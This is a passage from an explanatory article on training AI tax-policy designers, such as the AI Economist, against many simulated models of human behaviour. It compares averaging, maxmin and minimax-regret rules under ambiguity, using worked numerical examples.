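# Training AI policy designers against many models of how people behave

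## Policy designers trained in simulation and the behaviour they assume

An AI policy designer is a learning system that sets rules for a population, such as tax rates, subsidies or restrictions, and adjusts them to raise some measure of the population's welfare. Researchers train these systems on simulated people because governments get few chances to experiment with taxes on real ones, and records of past policies do not show how people would respond to an untried one. The simulated people follow a behavioural model, which specifies what they want, what they know, what they can do and how well they pursue their aims. A designer can learn to tax such a population very well and then do badly with a real one that behaves differently. Researchers can guard against this by training the designer against many behavioural models, so that its policy does not depend on any one of them being right.

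Most of these designers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step a program, called the agent, observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below one. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the method needs only sampled experience, so it suits problems where building a simulator is easier than writing down the whole economy and solving it. However, it offers weaker guarantees. The algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor solution without any sign of it.

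### Learning at two levels

The running example is the AI Economist, a tax designer from Salesforce Research that Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced in *The AI Economist* (2020). Most of the details below come from their 2021 paper, also called *The AI Economist*.

Four simulated workers (ten in some versions) move around a grid, gathering wood and stone and trading them on a market. They can build a house from one unit of each, which earns them 10 to 30 coins depending on their building skill. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the designer sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

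Each worker tries to maximize a utility that rises with money and falls with work:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's stock of coins and L is the labour it has done so far. Economists call this form isoelastic. The parameter η, set at 0.23, controls how quickly the utility of an extra coin falls as the worker's stock grows. One more coin adds about 0.35 units of utility to a worker who has 100 coins, and about 0.20 to a worker who has 1,000. The same curvature makes a worker prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, so η is also called risk aversion. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, a move or a gathering step takes 0.21, and a trade takes 0.05.

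These numbers already imply a response to taxes. If we ignore redistributed revenue, a worker who has 100 coins and the materials for a house that pays 10 coins gains from building it only if they keep at least about 6.1 of those 10 coins. The worker therefore stops building once the marginal tax rate passes roughly 39%.

The designer has its own objective, a measure of social welfare. The main one in the AI Economist is equality multiplied by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. Four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins have an equality of 0.67 and so a welfare of 67. Four workers with 17 coins each have a welfare of 68. This designer would therefore give up almost a third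 of the first economy's output to make it fully equal. Somebody has to make that value judgement before training starts. Zheng and colleagues also trained designers on a sum of utilities that gives more weight to workers with less money.

The workers learn how to live under the tax schedule, and the designer learns which schedule leads to high welfare once they have adapted. In game theory, the designer is a Stackelberg leader, a player who moves first and anticipates the responses, and the workers are followers. The leader looks for the tax rates τ that maximize welfare under b(τ), the behaviour that workers settle into at those rates. A designer that took today's behaviour as given would push every rate to 100%, because redistribution would appear to have no downside.

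The designer and the workers learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate. For a while they also forced the designer to set rates almost at random, so that the workers learned to respond to many schedules before the designer began to optimize. In a simple simulated economy where each worker makes a single choice, the designer recovered the tax rates that the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived analytically. In the four-worker grid world, it beat Saez's formula by 12% on equality times productivity, even though high earners had learned on their own to bunch their income into alternate years to lower their tax bill.

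### What a behavioural model has to fix

A behavioural model has to specify people's preferences, how they discount the future, what information they have, what they can do, how rational they are, and how they learn. A mistake in any of these can mislead the designer, and training will not reveal it, because the designer's reward comes from the same simulation that contains the mistake.

The first assumption is about preferences. In the earlier example of the worker and the 10-coin house, if η is 0.30 instead of 0.23, the worker stops building at a marginal tax rate of about 15%, not the 39% the simulation predicts. If the designer relies on its simulation and sets a rate of 30%, the worker won't build the house or pay tax on it. The error in η looks small, and data on real people would not easily rule it out.

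Economists often avoid specifying preferences in full and use a summary of behaviour, the elasticity of taxable income. It is the percentage by which income rises when the share a worker keeps of an extra coin rises by 1%. Saez's formula for the best marginal rate is

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

where e is the elasticity, G is the weight that society puts on money going to people above the income in question, and a describes the shape of the income distribution. When Zheng and colleagues estimated e by regression from incomes and taxes in their own simulation, they got about 0.87. The formula produced the highest welfare when they plugged in about 3. With G at 0.5 and a at 1.5, values picked only for illustration, the first figure gives a tax rate of 28% and the second a rate of 10%. Much of the mismatch came from trade. When a high tax led the best builder to build less, that worker also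 bought less wood and stone, and the incomes of the gatherers fell although the tax never touched them directly. So a summary of behaviour can fail even when the data come from the very economy in question.

Discounting matters most for policies whose benefits come late. The AI Economist uses a discount factor of 0.998 per step, so a coin one tax year ahead is worth 82% of a coin now. For people with a factor of 0.99, it would be worth 37%. A designer trained on the more patient population would overestimate how much the less patient people would respond to a subsidy for saving and how much they would shift income between years. Rawat finds that researchers using reinforcement learning in macroeconomics have barely examined how their results depend on the discount factor.

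The simulated workers also see the current tax rates and the marginal rate at the income they have earned so far. This lets them respond to a schedule like the one the designer learned, which put the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets to either side. If real taxpayers knew only the size of last year's bill, they could not respond in that way, and the designer would misjudge whom its schedule discourages from working.

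The list of actions available to simulated people may be the most consequential choice, because training cannot add a response that the list omits. Workers in the AI Economist can move, trade, build or do nothing, but they cannot hide income, emigrate or learn a new skill. If real people can do these things, the policy will raise less revenue than the designer expects.

Rationality and learning are harder to separate. The AI Economist assumes that workers pursue their own utility as well as their training allows. Real people show bounded rationality, departing systematically or at random from what serves their own aims. In Zheng and colleagues' 2020 trial with human players, for instance, people blocked one another from resources more often than the trained agents did. How fast people adapt also matters. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language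 models play both the designer and 100 workers. The designer reached 62% of the estimated best welfare when tax years lasted 8 steps, and 90% when they lasted 128, which was long enough for the workers to finish adjusting. A designer that judges a tax by people's first reactions, or assumes that they adjust faster than they do, is optimizing for a population that behaves differently from the real one.

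The Lucas critique holds that relations estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues argue that it does not apply to their method because their workers adapt to every new schedule. But the workers adapt only within the behavioural model, where the researchers fix their η, discount factor and list of actions.

### Policy design in 2026

Newer systems replace hand-written behaviour with language models or data. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, each worker is a language model with a short biography drawn from US census statistics. One is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. In one version of the experiment, a worker loses utility when the model judges that a person with that worker's biography would be dissatisfied. *TaxAgent* (2025) presents another language-model tax planner, also tested in simulation.

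In the most recent example, *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households on US expenditure surveys and let a language model test candidate taxes in the simulator before choosing one. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when the same language model chose taxes without the simulator. The comparison uses the same simulator in which the language model tested its taxes, so some improvement is unsurprising.

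The test of the households themselves is more informative. The simulated distribution of consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but the model poorly predicted how a given household would change its behaviour. A tax designer depends far more on these reactions than on people's average habits. For hours worked, the typical error was 94% as large as the spread of the actual changes, so the model explained only about a tenth of the variation. Yet the gain in GDP came largely from a 13% rise in hours.

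Rawat calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive". Rawat also notes that in most of this literature, convergence means that training stopped changing the policy, without proof of an equilibrium. All the designers described here are research systems. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and the later papers test their designers only in simulation.

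### The reality gap

Roboticists ran into this problem first. They train robots in simulation because real trials are slow and expensive, and they call the mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap". In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace the gap to physical effects the simulator leaves out, wrong parameter values and numerical approximation. For example, simulators often understate friction, so a controller trained in one may send commands too weak to move the robot. Learning makes the problem worse, because a learner that searches hard for reward will find and exploit the simulator's flaws.

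Simulations used to design policy can fail in similar ways to those used to train robots. They can omit an effect, by leaving tax evasion off the list of actions, or use a wrong parameter, such as a wrong η. The designer can also find a tax schedule whose whole advantage depends on a quirk of the simulated workers. The policy case is harder because a government cannot run the same population under two tax codes, whereas an engineer can measure friction on the actual robot.

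In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues tried an early remedy, adding random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. Muratore and colleagues consider the result arguably the first successful transfer from simulation to a real robot. Later work explained the benefit statistically. A controller's score in the simulations that trained it overstates how well it will do elsewhere, and on average the overstatement shrinks as the number of different simulations grows. This holds when the real environment comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, an assumption much easier to defend for friction than for human behaviour.

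Policy design has three remedies of this kind. Domain randomization draws new parameters for the simulated people, such as η, from a distribution in each episode. Ensemble training uses a finite collection of behavioural models that differ in structure as well as parameter values. Adversarial training searches an uncertainty set, the set of behavioural models that the policy ought to withstand, for the worst-case population, under which the current policy does worst. With any of these methods, the best policy will sometimes differ from one behavioural model to another, so the designer needs a rule for choosing a policy.

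## Bayesian averaging, maxmin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have proposed three main rules for choosing a policy when the best choice depends on which behavioural model is right. The comparison below uses W(π, m), the welfare that policy π yields under behavioural model m once the simulated people have adapted to the policy.

Bayesian averaging means giving each model a probability p(m) and choosing the policy with the highest average welfare:

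max_π Σ_m p(m) W(π, m)

Maxmin needs no probabilities. The designer finds the lowest welfare that each policy yields under any model, and chooses the policy for which this figure is highest:

max_π min_m W(π, m)

Minimax regret needs no probabilities either. A policy's regret under a model is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that model. The designer chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

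min_π max_m [ max_π′ W(π′, m) − W(π, m) ]

Suppose a designer has three policies to choose from and gives three behavioural models the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | Model 1 (0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 86 | 20 | 38 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 58 | 59.8 | 58 | 40 |

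Bayesian averaging picks A, which does well under the two likelier models but very badly under model 3. Maxmin picks C, which yields nearly the same welfare however people behave. Minimax regret picks B, which yields welfare within 15 of the best policy's under every model. By comparison, A falls 38 short under model 3, where C yields 58, and C falls 40 short under model 1.

A designer should discard a policy if another does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This rule is uncontroversial, but it eliminates none of these three policies. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a planner in this position can defend a choice as reasonable but cannot claim that it is optimal.

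### Risk and ambiguity

Economists speak of risk when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and of ambiguity when they do not. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why the difference matters. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe his thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, while urn B has red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer urn A. No single assignment of probabilities can justify this preference, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in urn B, and the two must sum to one.

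A policy designer faces both risk and ambiguity. One worker's luck within a simulation is risk, because the researchers programmed the odds. Whether real people have an η of 0.23 or 0.30 is closer to ambiguity. Data can rule out some values, but nobody has records of enough similar populations to count how often each value occurs.

### The case for averaging

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned every possibility a probability and maximized expected utility. The most contested condition is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if you would prefer one policy to another after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, you prefer that policy before you know.

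Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, argue for averaging on more practical grounds. Economists usually work out the best tax for their preferred parameter values and then check how the answer changes under others, but these checks seldom change the tax they recommend. Averaging produces a specific compromise, and an unlikely model still affects the choice if enough welfare is at stake under it.

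However, Savage's theorem does not help a designer choose the probabilities. They only have to be consistent with a person's choices, so they can be badly wrong about the world. In the example, if model 1 stays twice as likely as model 2, a designer who averages switches from A to B once the probability of model 3 exceeds 0.25. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a model of people's behaviour under an untried tax has a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.3.

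Defenders of averaging reply that such judgements are unavoidable. The macroeconomist Christopher Sims argues in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that people who never state their probabilities may follow procedures that imply beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them written down. Abraham Wald's complete class theorems lend some support by showing that, in many settings, any policy that survives the dominance test is also the best on average for some set of probabilities. Manski answers in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) that a planner cannot learn from this result which probabilities are credible.

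Lockwood and colleagues built their distribution from published estimates and a survey of economists. This approach seems workable for the elasticity of taxable income, which economists have studied for decades. It would be much harder to apply to the chance that people invent a new way to hide income. Lockwood and colleagues present averaging as the method to use if a planner can form a credible distribution.

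### The case for preparing for the worst

Wald proposed maxmin in 1950 for situations where no probability distribution exists or the decision-maker does not know it. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates its appeal with a puzzle from the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a long straight road, takes a nap and forgets which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point guarantees reaching the road within about 7.28 miles. The best possible path guarantees it within about 6.40 miles. The hiker can see the value of this guarantee without assigning probabilities to the road's direction.

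The hiker does know, though, that the road touches a circle with a one-mile radius around the starting point. A policy designer has no such objective list of possibilities, so the worst case depends on which behavioural models the researchers included.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maxmin from axioms, as Savage had done for averaging. They kept most of the usual axioms but weakened independence and added uncertainty aversion. The standard independence axiom requires that if you prefer option f to option g, you also prefer a mixture of f and any option h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same value in every state of the world. Uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

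Ellsberg's urn B shows why mixing can help. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black has an even chance of winning whatever is in the urn, so they face ordinary risk instead of ambiguity.

People who satisfy these axioms act as if they had a set P of probability distributions in mind and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. For policies, the rule is

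max_π min_{p ∈ P} Σ_m p(m) W(π, m)

If P contains a single distribution, this is Bayesian averaging. If P contains every possible distribution, this is the simple maxmin rule, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst model. A designer can also choose a set in between. Suppose it believes only that model 3 has probability at most 0.4 and that model 1 is twice as likely as model 2. The lowest averages are then 64 for A, 70 for B and 59.2 for C, so it chooses B.

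Barlevy doubts that the axioms justify recommending maxmin. They show that a person can prefer maxmin policies without contradiction, but not that anyone should. The set P describes a person's preferences, so it need not match the models that could be true.

### Objections to maxmin

Many critics object that an unlikely model can determine the policy. In the example, choosing C over B gains 8 under model 3 and loses 25 under model 1. Barlevy replies that without probabilities nobody can call the worst case unlikely, and that a policy suited to the worst case usually does well in similar cases too. This reply holds if the designer knows nothing about the probabilities, but not if the designer believes, even roughly, the example's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

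Sims's main complaint is that maxmin can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose a designer knows that model 1 has a probability of one third, but has no idea how to divide the remaining two thirds between models 2 and 3. Policy E yields welfare of 90 under model 1 and 0 under the others, while policy F yields 90 under model 2 and 0 under the others. The lowest average welfare across the possible divisions is 30 for E and 0 for F, so the designer prefers E. If both policies instead yield 90 under model 3, the lowest average stays at 30 for E but rises to 60 for F, and the designer switches to F. The two policies are equal under model 3 in both cases, so the change should not affect the choice between them.

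Violations of this kind can cost money. Someone might own two tickets, one that pays $100 if the ball from urn B is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. If the owner judges each ticket separately by its worst case, each is worth nothing, so the owner will sell each for a dollar. That means giving up a certain $100 for $2. Philosophers call a series of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

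Barlevy answers that expected-utility maximizers are open to some Dutch books too, and that a policymaker who understands the problem and still wants protection from the worst case is not making a mistake. The Dutch book against maxmin works only on someone who judges each choice in isolation, so a designer that sets a whole tax code at once is fairly safe, while one that reapplies maxmin every year may not be.

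Maxmin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that in a large class of policy problems, ignoring all the data is optimal for a maxmin planner. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an example in which a planner knows the average welfare under an existing policy and how many people would vote for a new one, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Because the losers might lose everything, a maxmin planner keeps the existing policy however large the majority against it.

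Sellers face a similar difficulty. In *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, Bayrak and Bichler (2025) consider a seller who knows only the smallest and largest amounts a buyer might be willing to pay. A seller who follows maxmin would charge the smallest amount.

Sims does see a use for maxmin, as a way to examine one's beliefs. A planner can find the maxmin policy, work out which probabilities would make it the best policy on average, and ask whether they are believable. In the example, averaging picks C only if model 3 has a probability of at least 71%. A designer that finds this absurd has a good reason to reject C. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did the same for interest-rate policy under four models of the euro-area economy. The probabilities that justified the maxmin policy heavily favored one of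 the four models. The method does not always work. For example, no probabilities would justify the hiker's 6.40-mile path if the aim were to minimize the expected distance.

Sims also worried that talk of robustness would distract people from the uncertainties that matter most. The monetary-policy papers he criticized guarded against small errors in a model's coefficients but ignored the possibility of a deflationary spiral and the fact that interest rates could not fall far below zero. Similarly, a tax designer could be trained against every plausible η while none of its simulated workers can hide income. Averaging doesn't correct this omission either, because a possibility that nobody included gets no weight.

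### The case for limiting regret

Savage thought maxmin too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed judging each policy by how far it falls short of what was achievable. If every policy leads to disaster under model 3, a designer using minimax regret does not sacrifice much under the other models to make that disaster slightly smaller. Manski, who has done the most to apply the rule to public policy, values it because the largest regret measures how much harm the planner's ignorance can do. In the voting example, a planner using minimax regret takes the votes into account, adopting the new policy when the share of voters in favour exceeds average welfare under the old one, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

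Minimax regret can also favour a mixture of policies. Suppose that an existing training subsidy yields a welfare of 50, and a new one would yield between 30 and 90. Maxmin keeps the existing subsidy, because 50 is more than 30. Under minimax regret, keeping it could cost 40 in lost welfare and replacing it could cost 20, so a planner who had to treat everyone alike would replace it. If the planner can divide people between the two, Manski's formula for the share to put on the new one is

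(U_new − L_old) / [(U_new − L_old) + (U_old − L_new)]

where L and U are the lowest and highest possible welfare of each subsidy. Here the share is 40/60, or two thirds. The largest regret falls from 20 to about 13, whether the new subsidy turns out to be very good or very bad. Many policies do not allow such a division, since few governments would put similar people under different income taxes.

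Manski (2012) also applied all three rules to a government that must decide how much to tax and spend on infrastructure without knowing people's preferences or how productive the spending will be. These applications do not cover populations with bounded rationality, although *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) suggests that planners could treat such populations in the same way.

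The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth policy, D, which yields welfare of 40, 40 and 95 under the three models. Its average is 45.5, its lowest welfare is 40 and its largest regret is 60, so no rule picks it. Averaging still picks A and maxmin still picks C, but minimax regret switches from B to C. D raises the best achievable welfare under model 3 from 58 to 95, so B's regret there rises from 8 to 45. C's regret under model 3 also rises, from 0 to 37, but its largest regret is still the 40 under model 1.

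Decision theorists call this menu dependence and say it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered it a very serious defect. Decades later, the economist Ken Binmore declared at a conference that it meant "Death to minimax regret". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such violations are very widespread when people use the rule.

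Manski replies that consistency across menus has no value in itself. A planner faces only one real menu, and minimax regret can always select a policy from it that no other policy dominates. The economist Amartya Sen likewise argued that whether the violation matters depends on the context. One could also argue that D is informative because it shows that much more was achievable under model 3 than anyone had thought.

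This defence is weaker when people can manipulate the menu. An official who wanted C could get it by proposing D. An AI designer's menu also depends on technical decisions, such as how many income brackets the designer can set. If researchers let it set an eighth bracket, its ranking of the seven-bracket schedules could change.

### Between averaging and the worst case

Some criteria use probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, apply an increasing function φ to the expected welfare under each model before averaging:

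max_π Σ_m p(m) φ(W(π, m))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ flattens as welfare rises, losses matter more than gains of the same size. Lockwood and colleagues note that extreme curvature leads to maxmin. With φ(W) = −1/W, example policy A is as good as a guaranteed welfare of 68, B as good as 78 and C as good as 60, so the designer picks B. This criterion is attractive because it separates the designer's beliefs, given by p, from its dislike of ambiguity, given by φ. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that, under this criterion, a stronger dislike of ambiguity changes behaviour in much the same way as a stronger dislike of risk.

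The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead imagine an opponent who can distort the planner's probabilities but pays a penalty for doing so. Applied to a family of behavioural models, their criterion is

max_π min_q Σ_m [ q(m) W(π, m) + θ q(m) log(q(m)/p(m)) ]

The opponent chooses the distorted probabilities q, and θ sets the penalty for moving away from p. With a very high θ the criterion is close to averaging, and with a very low θ it is close to maxmin. At θ = 20, A scores 61, B scores 76 and C scores 60. Hansen and Sargent also use a version with no penalty, in which the opponent can move only a limited distance from p. Choosing that limit is a separate problem.

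The version with a penalty escapes part of Sims's criticism because it obeys the sure-thing principle. Solving for the opponent's best choice of q shows that it ranks policies exactly as Klibanoff and colleagues' criterion does when φ(W) = −exp(−W/θ), and averaging any fixed function of welfare respects the principle. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) proves that, given its other axioms, preferences that obey the principle must take this form. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a broader class of criteria that allow other penalties. A penalty that is zero for the distributions in a set P and infinite for the rest gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

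A designer can also average over only the worst tail, meaning the worst outcomes that make up a fraction α of the probability. In finance this measure is called conditional value at risk. With α = 0.2, A's tail is model 3 and an equal weight of model 2, for an average of 50. B scores 65 and C scores 59. In this example the designer picks C if α is below 0.14, B if it is between 0.14 and 0.6, and A if it is higher. The choice of α is a value judgement, but α is easier to explain to a minister than the curvature of φ.

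### Which training method follows which rule

Domain randomization amounts to Bayesian averaging. The designer maximizes its average reward over episodes, and the distribution from which the researchers draw the parameters serves as p. Researchers who draw them uniformly because they have no better idea are still choosing probabilities, and that choice can affect which policy is chosen. If the three models in the example were equally likely, averaging would pick B (71.7) over A (66.7).

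Ensemble training can use any of the three rules. The designer can take a weighted average of its scores across the models (Bayesian averaging), take the lowest score (maxmin), or compare each score with the best possible under that model (minimax regret). Minimax regret takes more computing time because it requires first training a separate designer for each model to find the best achievable score.

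Adversarial training has a maxmin objective when the adversary's reward is the designer's loss of welfare. If the reward is the designer's regret, the objective becomes minimax regret. Penalizing the adversary for departing from the nominal model gives a worst-case objective like Hansen and Sargent's.

Researchers can train for the smooth and worst-tail criteria by changing how they combine rewards, but they must first average over episodes within each model. If they apply φ to single episodes, or keep only the worst episodes, the designer also learns to avoid bad luck within a model, treating risk as ambiguity.

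All of this assumes that training finds the optimum, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. This problem is most serious for maxmin, because its appeal is a guaranteed minimum. If the adversary fails to find the worst-case population, the designer's policy can perform worse than the minimum found in training.

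## Randomizing preferences and rationality during training

Domain randomization is the simplest way to train a designer against many behavioural models. It needs only a small change to ordinary training:

1. The researchers choose which features of the simulated people to vary and give each one a probability distribution. For example, they might let η, the risk-aversion parameter, take any value between 0.20 and 0.30 with equal probability.
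2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every feature and creates a population with those values.
3. The designer sets its policy, and the simulated people respond.
4. The training algorithm averages welfare over a batch of episodes and adjusts the designer to raise the average.

This is Bayesian averaging. The distribution in the first step is the prior, which assigns a probability to each population before anyone has seen how real people respond.

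Roboticists usually redraw the parameters once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues note that no rigorous theory supports this practice. There is good reason to do the same for simulated people, because if η changed at every step, workers would have no stable preferences to act on, and the designer would observe only the average of many values.

### The ranges are assumptions about people

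Suppose a designer wants to collect as much tax as possible from the worker in the earlier example, who has 100 coins and can build a 10-coin house. If η is known to be 0.23, the best rate is 39%, the highest at which the worker still builds. If training draws η evenly from 0.20 to 0.30, the best rate is about 25%, and the worker builds in roughly three quarters of episodes. If the researchers extend the range down to 0.16, the best rate rises to about 31%. It rises because the wider range includes workers who would tolerate a higher tax, even though the researchers have learned nothing new about real people.

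Researchers who want to sample patience evenly must choose whether to draw the discount factor or the planning horizon evenly. A discount factor γ corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so values from 0.99 to 0.998 correspond to horizons from 100 to 500 steps. If the researchers draw γ evenly, half of the populations have a horizon below 167 steps. If they draw the horizon evenly, half have one below 300 steps. The second method trains the designer on much more patient people, although both cover the same range and each is even in the quantity it draws.

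Most methods also draw each parameter independently. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can teach a robot the wrong things. The same could happen to a policy designer if, for instance, patience and wealth are correlated in reality but not in the simulator. The designer would give up welfare in realistic populations to do better in ones that do not exist. The number of simulations needed to estimate the average also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few that matter most.

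### What researchers can randomize

Preferences are the easiest feature to vary. Karten and colleagues use the same isoelastic formula as the AI Economist, with η as risk aversion, but apply it to income after tax and replace the labour term L with ψ l^δ, where l is hours worked. The parameter ψ sets how unpleasant work is, and δ sets how quickly it becomes more unpleasant as hours increase. When η = 0, a 1% fall in take-home pay per hour reduces hours by 1/(δ − 1) percent, which is 1% if δ is 2 and 0.25% if δ is 5. Choosing a range for δ therefore means assuming how strongly people respond to taxes, whereas ψ changes only how much they work to begin with.

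Researchers can vary patience by drawing the discount factor γ at random. This method assumes that each person's discount rate is the same for every future step. Evans and Ganesh (2024) point out in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the immediate present, may describe people better.

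The standard formula for noisy choice is the quantal response, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(U(a′)/λ)

An agent that maximizes expected utility plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are, makes each choice with the same probabilities. Programmers often call the entropy term an entropy bonus. With λ = 0.1, the worker in the example builds the house 96% of the time at a 30% tax and 2% of the time at a 50% tax. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 65% and 32%. People with a higher λ respond less sharply to taxes, so the designer's estimate of λ affects its tax rates much as its estimate of δ does.

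Evans and Ganesh use a more general version, in which people have habits and find it costly to depart from them. An agent with habitual choice probabilities q maximizes

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( U − λ D_KL(π‖q) ) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choice probabilities π are from the habit. A very high λ gives pure habit and a λ near zero gives nearly perfect rationality. If the habit is to choose every action equally often, a single choice follows the quantal response formula.

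People also differ in how far they think ahead about one another. In level-k models, a level-0 person follows a simple rule, and a level-k person chooses the best reply to someone one level below:

a_k = argmax_a U(a, a_{k−1})

In one laboratory experiment that Evans and Ganesh study, two retailers can each sell 50 units, but their supplier has only 90 and divides them in proportion to the retailers' requests. If a level-0 retailer asks for the 50 it needs, a level-1 retailer asks for about 63, level 2 for 78 and level 3 for 98. Fully rational retailers both ask for the maximum of 100. The participants most often asked for 60 to 80, which looks like level 1 or 2, but Evans and Ganesh reproduced the pattern with a model that penalizes departures from habit. The two explanations could predict different responses to a new rule, which is one reason to train on structurally different models as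 well.

The usual way to model limited attention is to charge people for information. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, subtract a cost from utility:

u − λ I(a; o), where I(a; o) = E [ log ( p(a, o) / (p(a) p(o)) ) ]

Here o is what a person could observe and a is what they do. The mutual information I is zero if the person's actions do not depend on the observation. Each source of information can have its own λ, so a simulated taxpayer might find last year's bill easy to check and the marginal rate hard to check. Mu and colleagues modeled an employer with limited attention who sets wages. The employer chose simpler pay schedules, which earned less profit but left workers better off. The formula would work equally well for taxpayers.

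### One network for every type

Drawing a new η takes no time, but simulated workers with that η have to learn their behaviour by trial and error. In principle, every draw therefore requires training a new population before the designer can learn anything from it.

Simulated workers need to learn how to trade with people who make mistakes, so it is not enough to train rational agents once and add random errors to their choices afterwards. Evans and Ganesh illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player trained against a rational opponent learns to play each move a third of the time. It will keep doing this against someone who always plays scissors, even though it should always play rock, because it never met such an opponent in training. Training a separate network for each worker solves this problem, but 100 workers require 100 networks, and every new value of λ requires more training.

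Evans and Ganesh instead train a single network that receives the agent's type as an input, alongside what the agent observes. During training, the network controls agents with many values of λ and learns how behaviour should change with λ. To simulate a new type, researchers then only need to change the input. The AI Economist's workers already learn to respond to many tax schedules, so researchers could combine the two methods by giving the network both the worker's type and the current taxes.

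However, the network only approximates each type's best behaviour, and it will be least accurate for combinations of type and tax that are rare in training. The designer may find a schedule that looks good only because of these errors. Researchers can check for this by fixing the final schedule, training fresh agents of a few types under it, and comparing the resulting welfare with the welfare under the network.

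### A varied population is not an uncertain one

Many economic simulators already contain people who differ from one another, but this variety does not represent uncertainty about what people are like. If each of 100 workers gets an η drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.05, their average η will typically be within 0.005 of 0.23. The designer therefore trains on practically the same society in every episode, and never on one whose average is 0.30.

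To represent that possibility, the simulator first draws the population's average, and perhaps its spread, to reflect what the researchers do not know about people in general. It then draws each person's value around that average to reflect differences between individuals.

The agents also need information about the first draw. A worker who knows only its own type will act as if surrounded by the average population from training, even in an episode where everyone else is unusually impatient. Researchers can give the network the population's parameters as an input, which assumes people are well informed, or give it memory so that workers can learn from what happens around them.

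### Designers that learn about the population

A designer can use memory in the same way. Suppose that everyone has an η of 0.23 or everyone has an η of 0.30, with equal probability, and that the example worker can build one house in each of ten tax years while holding about 100 coins. A designer that must choose one rate for all ten years does best with 39%. It collects 39 coins in total if η is 0.23 and nothing if η is 0.30, for an average of 19.5. A designer with memory can charge 39% in the first year, see whether people build, and cut the rate to 15% if they do not. It collects about 26 coins on average.

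In some problems no fixed rule works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which a controller tries to keep a quantity x near zero:

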